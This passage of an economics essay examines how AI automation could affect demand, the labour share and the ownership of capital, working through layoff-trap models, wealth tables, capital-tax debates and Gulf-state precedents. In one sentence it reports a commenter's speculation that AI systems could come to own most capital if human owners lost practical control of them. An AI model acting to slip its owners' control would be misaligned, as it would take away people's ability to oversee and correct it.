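In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), Rosa Luxemburg replied that he had proved nothing about the real economy. His argument rested on a table of Marx's in which every industry buys exactly what the others produce, and such a table can be extended indefinitely on paper. He also pointed out that industries making machines and materials were growing faster than those making consumer goods. Luxemburg answered that this happens wherever work becomes more productive, and would happen faster under socialism. She quoted the German Marxist Karl Kautsky, who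 observed that hundreds of firms may help make a single shirt, including those that produce the cotton, the rails and the steam engines.

Nikolai Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, asked what the coal and iron were for. If they were used only to produce more coal and iron, the remaining worker might as well "spit at the ceiling all day long". If some went to textile mills, more cloth would eventually reach the shops, and somebody would have to buy it. But Bukharin also rejected Luxemburg's view that a purely capitalist economy can never sell everything it produces, and followed Marx in treating overproduction as a crisis that comes and goes.

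Bukharin has the stronger argument, since people build machines to make things that somebody will use, though the users can be the owners. He thought capitalists could never consume so many goods, which would be true if the goods were all cloth. Trammell's point about new products suggests that machines could also make things the rich don't yet know they want.

### The arithmetic of spending

A simple example shows how much depends on investment. Suppose an economy can produce 100, and leave out government and foreign trade. Workers spend 95 percent of their income and owners spend 40 percent (invented figures, though richer people do generally save more). If wages are $W$, consumption is

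$$C = 0.95\,W + 0.40\,(100 - W) = 40 + 0.55\,W$$

Firms can sell everything only if somebody invests the rest, by buying machines, buildings or computers.

| Wages | Workers' consumption | Owners' consumption | Total consumption | Investment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57 | 16 | 73 | 27 |
| 40 | 38 | 24 | 62 | 38 |
| 20 | 19 | 32 | 51 | 49 |
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

Even with no wages, consumption falls by less than half, because owners receive the income that workers lose and spend some of it. But investment has to more than double.

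If wages fall to 20 and investment stays at 27, firms can sell only 78 of the 100 they produce, so they cut production. That reduces incomes and therefore spending, so firms cut again. If wages remain a fifth of income, output settles at about 55, where the 49 percent of income that people save equals the 27 that firms invest.

In Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), Brian Albrecht argues that demand can't disappear just because fewer people earn wages. He was responding to a widely read essay by the firm Citrini Research, which imagined AI layoffs pushing unemployment above 10 percent by 2028. Every dollar of output is income to somebody, he writes, so a fall in labour's share moves income to owners, who spend part of it and finance investment by saving the rest. He also expects lower prices to limit any fall in demand, because when AI makes a service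 cheap, customers have money left over for other things.

Every dollar of output is somebody's income whether output is 55 or 100, so we can't use that rule to predict which will happen. Albrecht's argument depends on owners' savings becoming investment.

### What would make owners invest so much?

Firms invest when they expect to sell what the new machines will make. Suppose the existing machines and buildings are worth three years' output and 5 percent of them wear out each year. Investing 21 percent of output is then enough to keep up with growth of 2 percent a year. Investing 49 percent makes sense for long only if the economy grows by about 11 percent a year, because otherwise firms would end up with machines they couldn't use. In a very fast automation boom, investment could therefore absorb the savings the boom generates. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, full automation leads to growth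 of 18 percent a year.

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, output is 32 percent higher than without AI, but total wages are about the same. At the spending rates above, consumption would rise from 73 to 86 because owners are richer, and investment would have to rise from 27 to about 46. If investment rose less, firms would have trouble selling the extra output even though workers as a group had lost nothing.

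Investment of that size is possible. China has invested more than 40 percent of its output every year for about two decades. But the state directed much of that investment, and some of the factories sold their goods abroad. The world as a whole can't export what its people can't afford.

Firms may also invest because they fear falling behind a rival. The economist James Crotty, whose work John Ganz describes in his newsletter Unpopular Front, argued that this fear often leads firms to invest in things they think are overpriced. This would keep spending high for a while, even if the investment later turned out to be unprofitable.

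Interest rates are also supposed to support demand. If people save more than firms want to invest, rates fall and asset prices rise, which makes borrowing to invest more attractive. Equitable Growth's *Say's Law* describes this as the usual nineteenth-century reply to worries about saving. Keynes answered that rates might not fall far enough. People can hold money instead of lending it, so a central bank can't push rates much below zero. The Federal Reserve kept its rate near zero from December 2008 to December 2015, and demand took years to recover. Over that period, unemployment rose from 7 percent to a peak of 10 before falling to 5.

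Low interest rates also encourage households to borrow. The loans can replace lost wages for some time, but the interest on them then moves more income to lenders.

Governments can make up for weak demand. In the example with wages at 20 and investment at 27, a government could borrow 22 from the owners and spend it on schools or hospitals, and firms would again sell everything they produce. Or it could tax owners 40 and give the money to people without wages. If those people spent it as workers do, consumption would return to 73. These remedies are known, and as Kalecki argued, the main difficulty is getting governments to use them.

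### The layoff trap

In *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026), Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas ask why firms would keep laying off workers if they could all see that the layoffs were destroying their own sales.

In their model, several firms sell the same product, and each decides what fraction of its jobs to give to AI. One of their examples, scaled to a wage of $100,000, has seven firms. AI does a worker's job for $30,000, so each replacement saves the firm $70,000. A laid-off worker gets back 30 percent of the lost pay from a new job or benefits, which leaves a loss of $70,000. Workers spend half their income on the industry's product, so each layoff reduces the industry's sales by $35,000. The seven firms share this loss equally, so the firm that made the layoff loses only $5,000 in sales.

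Some jobs are harder to automate than others, so the cost of converting a job starts at zero and rises by $1,000 with each percent of the workforce the firm has already replaced. A firm keeps automating as long as the $70,000 saving exceeds the conversion cost plus its own $5,000 in lost sales, so it stops at 65 percent of its workforce. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full $35,000 in lost sales and stop at 35 percent.

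| Per original job | No automation | Firms decide together | Firms compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs replaced | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Gain in profit | $0 | $6,125 | $1,625 |
| Workers' income | $100,000 | $75,500 | $54,500 |

Workers and owners would both be better off if all firms automated less than they do under competition. But a firm that holds back alone still loses sales when its rivals lay off workers, so its best choice is to automate 65 percent whatever the others do, and an agreement to automate less would not last. A monopolist would stop at 35 percent because it would bear the whole loss of sales from its layoffs. With a very large number of firms, each would automate 70 percent.

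Firms can even end up with lower profits than if AI had never existed. This happens if jobs cost nothing to convert and AI saves less per job than the industry loses in sales. For example, if AI did a $100,000 job for $80,000, each layoff would save the firm $20,000 and cost the industry $35,000 in sales, yet every firm would automate completely. Cheaper AI makes this less likely because it increases the saving but not the lost sales.

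### Why an automation tax, and what the result rests on

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge each remedy by whether it changes how many jobs a firm wants to replace. A basic income gives the industry more customers, but a firm's sales rise by the same amount whether or not it lays anyone off, so firms automate just as much. A tax on profits takes the same fraction however much a firm earns, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Giving workers shares or retraining them helps somewhat, because it replaces some of the lost spending. An agreement among some firms to automate less would not bind the others, and even its members would gain by breaking it.

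A tax on each automated job does change how much firms automate. In the example, the right tax is $30,000, the part of the lost sales that falls on rivals. Each firm then stops automating at 35 percent. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, and the tax could fall as more displaced workers found good jobs. However, firms might move the automated work to a country without the tax.

A policy doesn't have to pass this test to ensure that people can buy the output. A basic income funded by taxing owners would support demand even if it prevented no layoffs, because it would move money to people who spend a larger share of it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that it would raise profits and living standards, and see it as a complement to the tax.

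The result also depends on how owners use their profits and what jobs displaced workers find. In the basic model, owners spend nothing on the industry's product, and their savings don't finance investment that would create other customers. If owners spent half their profits on the product, the trap in the example would disappear, because $35,000 of each $70,000 cost saving would come back as sales. The trap would also disappear if displaced workers found jobs that paid as well as their old ones. If they found better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. But most evidence suggests that displaced workers lose income, at least for some years.

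Falling wages narrow the trap in the model but don't remove it. The model has no central bank to cut interest rates when spending falls, and no government to make up the lost spending.

In the basic model, firms make the same quantity of goods however many workers they replace, and weaker demand only lowers the price until everything sells. The losses in the table are measured in money, so they leave out the benefit to buyers of cheaper goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that money totals understate such gains when AI raises output. Their model explains well why competing firms might automate too much, but it doesn't show that goods would go unsold.

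In a November 2026 revision, they claim somewhat less, writing that the mechanism "can survive in general equilibrium under adjustment frictions", meaning in a whole economy where workers and firms are slow to adapt, and that other remedies "need not eliminate it".

### Two outcomes instead of one

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) is a direct response. In its model, every firm already uses AI and chooses between a full team of specialists working with AI and a smaller team that leaves most of the work to AI. The team is a fixed cost, while the firm pays for AI according to use. The full team gives better service, so the firm keeps more of each dollar of sales.

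Suppose a firm spends 30 cents of each dollar of sales on a full team and 10 cents on AI. With a smaller team, it spends 10 cents on the team and 30 cents on AI.

| | Sales of 120 | Sales of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit with a full team | 78 | 42 |
| Profit with the smaller team | 74 | 46 |

If every firm in a town keeps its team, wages keep local sales high and each firm does best by keeping its team. If they all automate, sales fall and each does best by automating. In this example, each firm earns 78 in the first case and 46 in the second, but no firm can get back to 78 by rehiring if the others don't. The outcome can therefore depend on what firms expect the others to do. In the layoff trap, by contrast, automating is the better choice for each firm whatever the others do.

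Banerjee and Wang propose payments from firms that automate to firms that keep their teams. The payments would stop once the teams were back, since high employment would then sustain itself. Banerjee and Wang also find that rebuilding teams costs more than it is worth if too few are left.

The argument that AI reduces demand fits a town or region better than a whole country. In that argument, demand falls mainly because local firms pay an AI supplier elsewhere, but someone there receives the money. In the United States, many of the suppliers are American, and they spend heavily on data centres.

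Other critics accept the trap but not the tax as proposed. Ganz sees in the trap Marx's idea that competition forces firms to act in ways that harm them all, and he considers a tax too mild. He wants society to decide together how much to invest and how fast to automate. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, likes the tax but would let firms avoid it by sharing the gains, for example through a four-day week at full pay. He also disagrees with the finding on basic income.

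### Is demand short now?

The American economy didn't seem to lack customers in late 2026. Growth and inflation were both high, and a general shortage of demand would normally slow both. Labour's share of income has been falling for years, and spending by others has made up the difference.

In a briefing for the Economic Policy Institute, Josh Bivens notes that spending on AI has been strong while other parts of the economy have been weak. He thinks rising share prices, which make shareholders feel rich enough to spend more, have supported demand more than AI investment has, and that both could fall sharply. Jason Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) estimates that building data centres has raised US output by only about 0.3 percent so far, since most of the equipment is imported, and that the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6 percent.

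The rich already do a large part of the buying. Mark Zandi, the chief economist of Moody's Analytics, estimated in 2025 that the top tenth of American households by income accounted for nearly half of consumer spending, though household surveys suggest a much smaller share. An economy can therefore depend heavily on a minority of its customers, and a fall in share prices would then hurt sales more. But many of these households live on high salaries, so the figure doesn't show that owners of capital alone could keep up demand.

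A slump is most likely if layoffs come faster than new investment, or if an investment boom ends before wages have recovered. Smith (2026), discussing the Citrini essay, also considers a financial crisis in which AI ruins companies that have borrowed heavily, though he thinks it unlikely. In any of these cases, central banks and governments could replace much of the missing spending, as they did after 2008 and in 2020, but they might act late or do too little.

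A permanent shortage of demand is harder to defend. It would require owners to save a large part of their income indefinitely without investing it or finding anything new to buy, and governments to do nothing about it. Many models of full automation, including Korinek and Suh's, can't test whether this would happen, because they assume that all savings are invested. Milanović's claim that profits would have to vanish is too strong, since owners, governments and other firms can all buy the output.

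Finding customers for the output would not by itself support people who had lost their wages. When wages are 20 and investment is 49, firms sell everything they make, but workers' consumption falls from 57 to 19. Any other income would depend on whether workers own some of the machines or receive part of what the machines earn.

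## Who would receive the income that machines earn?

Machines' earnings go to their owners, so when machines replace workers, what happens to a group's income depends on how much capital the group owns as well as on what it earns from work. If the labour share is $\lambda$, and a group earns a fraction $p$ of all wages and owns a fraction $k$ of all capital, its share of national income before taxes and transfers is

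$$s = p\,\lambda + k\,(1-\lambda)$$

The formula treats every dollar of capital as earning the same return.

Suppose the poorer half of a country earns 20 percent of wages and owns 3 percent of capital. With a labour share of 60 percent, it gets 12 percent of national income from work and 1.2 percent from capital, or 13.2 percent in all. If the labour share falls to 20 percent, it gets 4 percent from work and 2.4 percent from capital, or 6.4 percent. Output would then have to slightly more than double for the group to earn as much as before.

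| Labour share | Poorer half's share of income | Rise in output that keeps its income level |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13.2% | – |
| 45% | 10.7% | 24% |
| 20% | 6.4% | 106% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 243% |
| 0% | 3.0% | 340% |

Output takes about 37 years to rise by 106 percent if it grows 2 percent a year, and less than five years at the 18 percent a year that Korinek and Suh simulate under full automation. In the extreme scenario for 2030 that Korinek and colleagues modelled, the labour share falls to about 45 percent and output is 32 percent higher than without AI, so this group would be about 7 percent better off.

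Each one-point fall in the labour share lowers the group's share of national income by 0.17 points, because the group earns 20 percent of wages but owns only 3 percent of capital. A group with 20 percent of both would receive 20 percent of national income whatever happened to the labour share.

### Who owns American wealth

The 3 percent in the example is close to the real American figure. In the second quarter of 2026, the bottom half of households held 2.3 percent of household wealth (everything households own minus their debts) and the richest 1 percent held 32.5 percent, according to *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026). The top 1 percent's share was the highest since the Federal Reserve's series began in 1989.

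| Households, ranked by wealth | Number | Share of wealth | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 137,000 | 15.0% | $204 million |
| Rest of the top 1% | 1.2 million | 17.5% | $26 million |
| Next 9% | 12.3 million | 36.4% | $5.5 million |
| Next 40% | 54.7 million | 28.8% | $980,000 |
| Bottom 50% | 68.4 million | 2.3% | $63,000 |

The bottom half's share was 3.5 percent in 1989 and peaked at 4.1 percent in 1992. It fell below 1 percent after the housing crash of the late 2000s, because these households hold much of their wealth in mortgaged homes.

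Ownership of companies is even more unequal than wealth overall. The top 1 percent held $32.9 trillion in company shares and mutual funds, about 51 percent of the total, and the bottom half held $374 billion, according to Duprey (2026), in *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock*. The bottom half's holdings were about 0.6 percent of the total, or about $5,500 per household. The St. Louis Fed's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) put the bottom half's share at 1.1 percent a quarter earlier.

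*Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) reports that only 19 percent of American families owned shares directly in 2025, and that their typical holding was $30,000. If those shares paid 4 percent a year, the family would receive $1,200 a year, slightly less than the median full-time worker earns in a week. Many more families own shares through retirement accounts, but 42 percent of Americans owned no shares at all in 2022.

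According to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, the Fed bases these estimates on a household survey that it runs every three years, and it fills in the quarters between surveys. Small quarterly changes therefore mean little. The accounts also assume that every group holds the same mix of shares, so they can't show who owns the AI companies. Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, makes this point in Osmonbekov (2026), *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*. He also thinks the recent gains at the very top may reflect an unusual stock market more than a lasting change in the economy.

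The Fed does not count expected Social Security pensions as wealth. These pensions are worth a lot to the bottom half, but they depend on other people's wages.

### Why machines might keep paying their owners

Unequal ownership matters less while most income goes to workers. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel say they think AI could change that. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

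In the past, the return on capital fell as capital accumulated. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers become plentiful, the return on them falls and the people who can swing them become more valuable. When the rich saved more, they lowered the return on everyone's capital and raised wages. If robots could swing the hammers, there would be no shortage of workers to use them, and new capital would remain useful.

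The table compares the two cases in an invented economy. A worker with one machine produces $100,000 a year, which the worker and the machine's owner split equally. Each machine costs $100,000. The returns do not subtract wear and tear.

| Machines per worker | Return, if machines replace workers poorly | Owners' share of income | Return, if machines replace workers easily | Owners' share of income |
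|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 22% | 33% | 43% | 59% |
| 4 | 8% | 20% | 38% | 67% |
| 10 | 2% | 9% | 33% | 76% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 1% | 28% | 91% |

Wages rise whether machines replace workers poorly or easily. With ten machines per worker, wages reach about $165,000 in the poor case, where the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and $104,000 in the easy case, where it is 2. This elasticity measures how readily firms swap workers for machines when prices change.

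Most evidence suggests that machines have been poor substitutes for workers in the past. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this result to be robust for the United States. The long stability of capital's and labor's shares of income also suggests this. Capital's share has risen recently, but the rise doesn't clearly show that machines have become better substitutes. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie, who traced much of the rise to housing and to firms raising prices further above their costs.

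### How inequality could keep growing

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before taxes and transfers and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same rate of return, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

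They expect the real figure to be higher, because some kinds of wealth would earn more than others. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house in Kansas City does nothing to help build or run robots. The Gini coefficient for ownership of company shares is probably well over 0.9.

Differences in saving and returns would then widen the gap every year. If one family's fortune grows 8 percent a year and another's grows 5 percent, the ratio of the first to the second quadruples in 50 years. The rich have usually saved more of their income, and they can invest in young companies before those companies go public. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now, and someone with an ordinary retirement account can't easily invest in private firms.

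New entrepreneurs' fortunes have often displaced old ones. Trammell and Patel think this would stop if AI systems did the work of entrepreneurs, since the owners of those systems would get the gains. Most children of poor parents would also lose the chance to get rich by working. Families could still lose a fortune by spending it, but their heirs would find it very hard to earn it back.

This is why Trammell and Patel want a tax on capital that takes a larger fraction from larger fortunes. The tax would have to be global because investors can choose where to put their money. If capital earned 5 percent a year and investors put all their new money into a low-tax country, that country would have twice as much capital as an equal-sized rival after about a decade. If returns were several times higher, it would take a year or two. Workers' skills currently tie capital to particular places, but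 robot factories could go almost anywhere.

### Albrecht's objections

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise a great deal but doubts that it would reach 100 percent. That would require either that people have no advantage at anything or that capital grows without limit while wages lag behind.

Capital keeps growing only while new machines earn enough to satisfy investors. Albrecht supposes that savers want 3 to 5 percent a year for waiting to spend their money. A machine's earnings must also cover its loss of value, which for AI hardware is perhaps 30 percent a year because fast progress makes it obsolete quickly. A new machine would then have to earn at least 33 percent of its price each year, however many machines already existed.

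In the table's easy case, the return falls to 33 percent at about ten machines per worker. After that, investment would only replace worn-out machines, and workers would keep about 24 percent of income. If machines lost only 10 percent of their value a year, investment in additional machines would never stop, because the return in this example never drops below 25 percent. Technical progress lets machines replace workers but also makes machines obsolete, and nobody knows which effect will be stronger.

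Albrecht also thinks a tax on capital would mostly hurt workers. Suppose savers insist on 3 percent after tax and the government takes a tenth of what owners earn after wear and tear. Machines have to earn slightly more, so investors stop at nine machines per worker. Each worker's annual pay falls by about $3,100, and the tax raises about $3,000 per worker. Workers would be no better off even if the government gave them all the revenue. Getting every country to adopt the tax would not help, since people could still avoid it by saving less.

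This argument is strongest over decades and while wages are a large part of income. Owners can't undo investments they have already made, so they would pay much of the tax at first. If rich people save mainly because they have more than they want to spend, or because they want to leave a fortune, they may keep saving even at a lower return, and the tax would fall on them. Trammell and Patel agree that the tax would slow growth but think it is worth it. They mostly describe an economy where workers have little wage income left to lose, while Albrecht describes the years before that.

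Some other replies question the assumptions about policy or ownership. The economist Basil Halperin notes that governments could tax consumption or land. Trammell and Patel answer that a consumption tax could equalise living standards but would leave ownership, and the power that comes with it, as concentrated as before. A commenter on their essay argues that today's rich might not keep their wealth, because rapid change would create new kinds of assets that AI systems understood better than human investors. Over time, AI systems could then come to own most of the capital. For that to happen, the law would have to let AI systems own property, or their human owners would have to lose control of them in practice.

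Unequal gains can also come with more saving and higher living standards. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models a case in which AI raises productivity enough for households to save more. Total consumption rises, and the return on investment falls as capital builds up, much as it did in the past.

### Capitalists and workers

In March 2026 the finance economists Philip Bond and Lukas Kremens argued that an economy can approach full automation slowly and still leave workers a share of income above zero. Korinek and Suh's formulas show how. If people do 10 percent of tasks and there are 81 machines per worker, labour gets half of all income. If people's part shrinks to 1 percent and the number of machines stays the same, labour's share falls to about 1 percent. But if automation is slow enough for the number of machines to reach about 9,800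 per worker by then, labour still gets half, because the few tasks left to people have become so valuable.

Even if the labour share stays positive, some people may receive none of the income from machines. Bond and Kremens also find that unequal access to good returns splits people into capitalists and workers. Suppose everyone needs a return of 4 percent a year to be willing to put off spending. People who can earn 8 percent will save, and their wealth will grow, while people who can earn only 2 percent are better off spending what they earn. Eventually, people with access to good investments own nearly all the capital, and the others live on their wages.

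In a society divided like this, workers earn all the wages and own none of the capital, so their share of income is the labour share. They would gain if automation raised wages, as Autor and Kausik expect in today's rich countries, but they would get nothing from a rise in profits.

### When land, energy or chips are scarce

Income tends to go to the owners of whatever is hardest to produce more of, which may not be the machines. Suppose an hour of an AI system's work is worth $50 to a customer and costs $5 in electricity and upkeep. While chips are scarce, their owners can charge close to $50. Once firms can make plenty of chips, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of the chips, electricity and upkeep, and customers keep most of the gain. If electricity then runs short, its price rises, and the gain passes to the owners of power stations, fuel and suitable sites.

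Chip owners may not keep their advantage for long. Companies can build more chip factories, though this takes years. Trammell and Patel also cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 percent of their value a year. Land lasts, and nobody can make much more of it, so landowners could keep collecting rent without reinvesting.

Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources now earn about 5 percent of world income, and they see few signs of a rise. They think the share could eventually approach 100 percent if people filled the world with solar panels and robot factories, but that it may stay low for a long time. A land tax does not reduce the amount of land, but it cannot raise more than land earns, so for now it could not fund much redistribution.

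Homeowners would not necessarily gain much from a land shortage, even though they own land. A median-priced American house costs $411,000, enough to buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value comes from the building and from being near other people, which robot factories don't need.

### Countries that own few machines

The same formula works for countries, if we count the capital their residents own anywhere in the world. Suppose a group of poor countries earns 10 percent of the world's wages and owns 2 percent of its capital. With a labour share of 60 percent, the group gets 6.8 percent of world income. If the labour share falls to 20 percent, it gets 3.6 percent, and world output has to rise by almost 90 percent for the group's income to stay level.

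Poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years. They had many workers with little equipment, so imported machines and methods raised output quickly. Companies also built factories there because wages were low. Trammell and Patel, following Korinek and Stiglitz, expect this catch-up to slow or stop if machines can replace workers, since cheap labour would no longer attract investment. Incomes per person would then roughly follow each country's starting capital per person.

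Some countries could sell energy or sites to AI companies. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. The host country collects rent, taxes and a few wages, while the profits go to the owners abroad. Foreigners can also own a country's natural resources, as they do about half of South Africa's. Even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, the 5 percent share would limit what they got.

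People in poor countries would still benefit from cheaper goods, medicines and advice, but their governments would have much less to redistribute. The United States can tax Americans who own AI companies and pay the money to other Americans, whereas Bangladesh cannot tax those owners. A country can avoid this problem if it buys foreign assets in time. Norway has less than a tenth of 1 percent of the world's people, but its government invested its oil income abroad and now owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares.

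### Giving workers a stake

In *Who owns the robots rules the world* (2015), the Harvard economist Richard Freeman argued that the effect of robots on workers depends on who owns the robots. Suppose a robot can do someone's $60,000 job for $20,000 a year. If the worker owns the robot and rents it to the firm for the old wage, the worker keeps $40,000 a year after covering the robot's cost and does not have to work. If the firm owns the robot, the worker gets nothing and has to look for another job. Freeman therefore wants workers to own part of the capital that could replace them, through employee share ownership, profit-sharing and similar schemes.

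The income formula supports him. In the first example, the poorer half could keep its 13.2 percent of income at a labour share of 20 percent if it owned 11.5 percent of capital instead of 3. The additional 8.5 percent of American household wealth is worth about $16 trillion, or about $230,000 for each of the 68 million households in the bottom half, nearly four times their present average wealth.

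Employee ownership would not help people without a job, and a cleaner or a teacher may work for an employer that has no shares to give. People who own shares mainly in their own firm also take a large risk. If the firm fails, for example because another company's AI puts it out of business, they lose their job and their savings together. When Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001, many of its employees lost retirement savings that they had kept in its shares. A stake in many companies would protect workers better, though it would not give them the influence over their own workplace that some supporters of employee ownership want.

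Poor households may also lose their stake if they have to sell their shares after losing a job or falling ill. About a quarter of Americans now have no wealth or more debts than assets. If the rich kept saving more and earning higher returns, ownership would become concentrated again. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for small investors to pool their money and for fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public, which would narrow the gap in returns.

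Building up capital by saving from wages also takes a long time. The median full-time American worker earns about $65,000 a year. Someone who saved a tenth of that for 30 years, at a return of 5 percent after inflation, would have about $430,000. Drawing 4 percent of that each year would provide about $17,000, or roughly a quarter of the wage. After ten years of saving, drawing 4 percent would provide about $3,300 a year.

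## Does the history of people living without jobs show that everyone could?

Saving from wages is slow, so most people who lost their jobs in the next ten or twenty years would need another source of income. Some writers find this less worrying, reasoning that if 112 million American adults manage without a job today, perhaps everyone could.

### The argument from precedent

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, make the fullest case for this view. They expect full automation to push wages very low, possibly below what people need to survive, and they still expect most people to end up much richer. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

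1. Capitalist countries have always had many people without paid work.
2. Those people lived on other income, from family, property or the state.
3. As countries grew richer, they spent more on supporting people without jobs.
4. Machines that did all the work would make countries far richer still.
5. So everyone could live well without wages.

Their main example is child labour. They say machines made families rich enough to do without their children's earnings, so parents sent the children to school, and laws and attitudes changed too. They think the same could happen to adult work, which future laws might even treat as inhumane. They also cite public social spending, such as pensions, health care and unemployment benefits, which in developed countries has risen from under 10 percent of output in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent.

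They call a tenfold rise in output a very conservative guess. They calculate that if US tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult more than $150,000 a year on average. For today's 276 million adults, that would cost about $41 trillion a year, which is more than the country now produces but about an eighth of what it would produce after a tenfold rise.

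All three run Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. This gives them a commercial reason to expect a happy result, though it doesn't make them wrong. They also admit that people who own almost nothing when wages collapse could lead "dreary lives, and perhaps even starve". They think this risk is small for citizens of high-income democracies, which already redistribute a great deal of money even though many rich people would prefer otherwise.

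### Who paid, and why

Most people without jobs have lived on somebody else's wages, through a parent, a husband or a payroll tax. Full automation would remove that source of income. The difference is clearest with child labour, which declined largely because parents earned more. Families received that higher pay directly, without any government having to distribute it. Barnett and colleagues expect parents' wages to collapse as well, so the money would have to reach families some other way.

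Most people who lived on income from property owned the property themselves. English poor relief is the main historical example of a state taxing property owners to support people who had nothing. In 1803 the average recipient got a little under a fifth of average income. If a country became ten times as rich as it is today, that share would be nearly twice today's average income, so even such limited relief could keep people comfortable. If output grew by only a third, the same share would be about a quarter of today's average.

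Much of the past support for people without jobs was tied to work they would do later or had already done. Taxpayers paid for schools partly because children would grow up to work, and pensions have mostly been a return for past work. An American normally needs ten years of paid work to qualify for a Social Security pension. Even Britain's 1908 pension, which required no contributions, excluded people who had habitually failed to work when they could. These reasons would not apply to someone born into a fully automated economy, who would never work or be expected to.

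People disabled since childhood may be the closest precedent, since many countries support them whether or not they have ever worked. In the United States, the federal government pays those with little other income at most $994 a month in 2026. People who could work but had no job, family or property have usually done worse, like the English paupers who had to enter a workhouse to get help.

### Would support grow with output?

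Over the past century, richer countries have generally spent a larger share of their income on people without jobs. Wealth made higher spending possible, but politics determined how much countries spent. France spends nearly a third of its output this way and the United States about a fifth, although Americans are richer. England cut its spending on the poor sharply in the 1830s, in the middle of the Industrial Revolution.

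Tax revenue might also grow more slowly than output. Dorrell reports that taxes on employment made up just over 67 percent of US government revenue in 2024, and 46 percent in Britain. A government that collects $67 from employment taxes and $33 from other taxes would collect $330 if output rose tenfold, wages disappeared and the other taxes grew with output. Its revenue would be a little over three times as large instead of ten times, and the $150,000 payment would shrink to about $50,000.

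People could still live on $50,000, and a government could raise more by taxing capital more heavily. Public budgets would be tighter with less growth. In the extreme scenario for 2030 by Korinek and colleagues, output is 32 percent higher than without AI but total pay is about the same. On the same assumptions, revenue would rise only 11 percent while unemployment tripled. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models this in more detail. In its main version, automation raises both output and wages, but the government's deficit still grows because labour's share of income falls and governments tax labour at a higher rate than capital.

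Barnett and colleagues are probably right that output would be much higher if most people had lost their jobs to machines, because if machines could do everything, their owners could keep building more of them. But the job losses might come years before most of the wealth. Output takes about 14 years to grow tenfold at 18 percent a year, the rate in Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation, and more than a century at 2 percent.

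### How the Gulf states share oil income

Barnett and colleagues compare people in an automated economy to the citizens of Qatar. Migrants make up about 94 percent of Qatar's workforce, while citizens receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month and can retire as early as 50. The comparison is useful because the money comes mainly from gas and oil, so citizens' living standards depend little on what they produce.

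But many Qatari citizens have jobs. About 54 percent are in the workforce, according to the Government Communications Office's *Ministry of Labour unveils national strategy for effective workforce 2024 2030*, compared with 61.8 percent of American adults. Gulf Labour Markets and Migration's *Qatar*, which reproduces the official labour force survey, breaks down their employment by type of employer.

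| Qatar's workforce, 2024 | Citizens | Foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| Government departments | 88,722 | 77,291 |
| State-owned companies | 15,828 | 64,274 |
| Part-state companies | 11,454 | 27,727 |
| Private firms | 10,223 | 1,765,650 |
| Private households (maids, drivers, cooks) | 0 | 169,205 |
| Other | 1,250 | 8,882 |
| Total | 127,477 | 2,113,029 |

More than four-fifths of these citizens work for the government or a company it wholly owns, and only 8 percent work for private firms.

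Kuwait is similar. According to the IMF's *Kuwait* (2026), about 80 percent of Kuwaitis with a job work for the government, where they work shorter hours and earn 40 to 60 percent more than in comparable private jobs. Public sector pay costs over 31 percent of the country's output. Cheap electricity and fuel cost the state another 7 percent, and households that use more energy get more of the benefit.

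In the Institute of Current World Affairs' *Kuwait*, a former art teacher describes many government jobs there as a way of passing oil money to citizens, who are almost never fired. In one case, an employee drew a salary for over a decade without turning up. So the Gulf states are good evidence that a government can support its citizens for decades from income they did little to produce. They are weaker evidence about life without jobs, because citizens receive much of the money as salaries.

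Kuwait also has large savings. The IMF estimates that its state investment fund was worth about 640 percent of annual output at the end of 2025, or roughly $1 trillion. That is about $670,000 for each of the country's 1.5 million citizens, and drawing 4 percent a year would provide each of them with about $27,000 annually. Savings like these matter when the main source of income fails. In April 2026 the World Bank's *Kuwait* reported that conflict in the Middle East had stopped all of the country's oil exports, and forecast that output would fall 6.4 percent that year.

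### Who would be the citizens?

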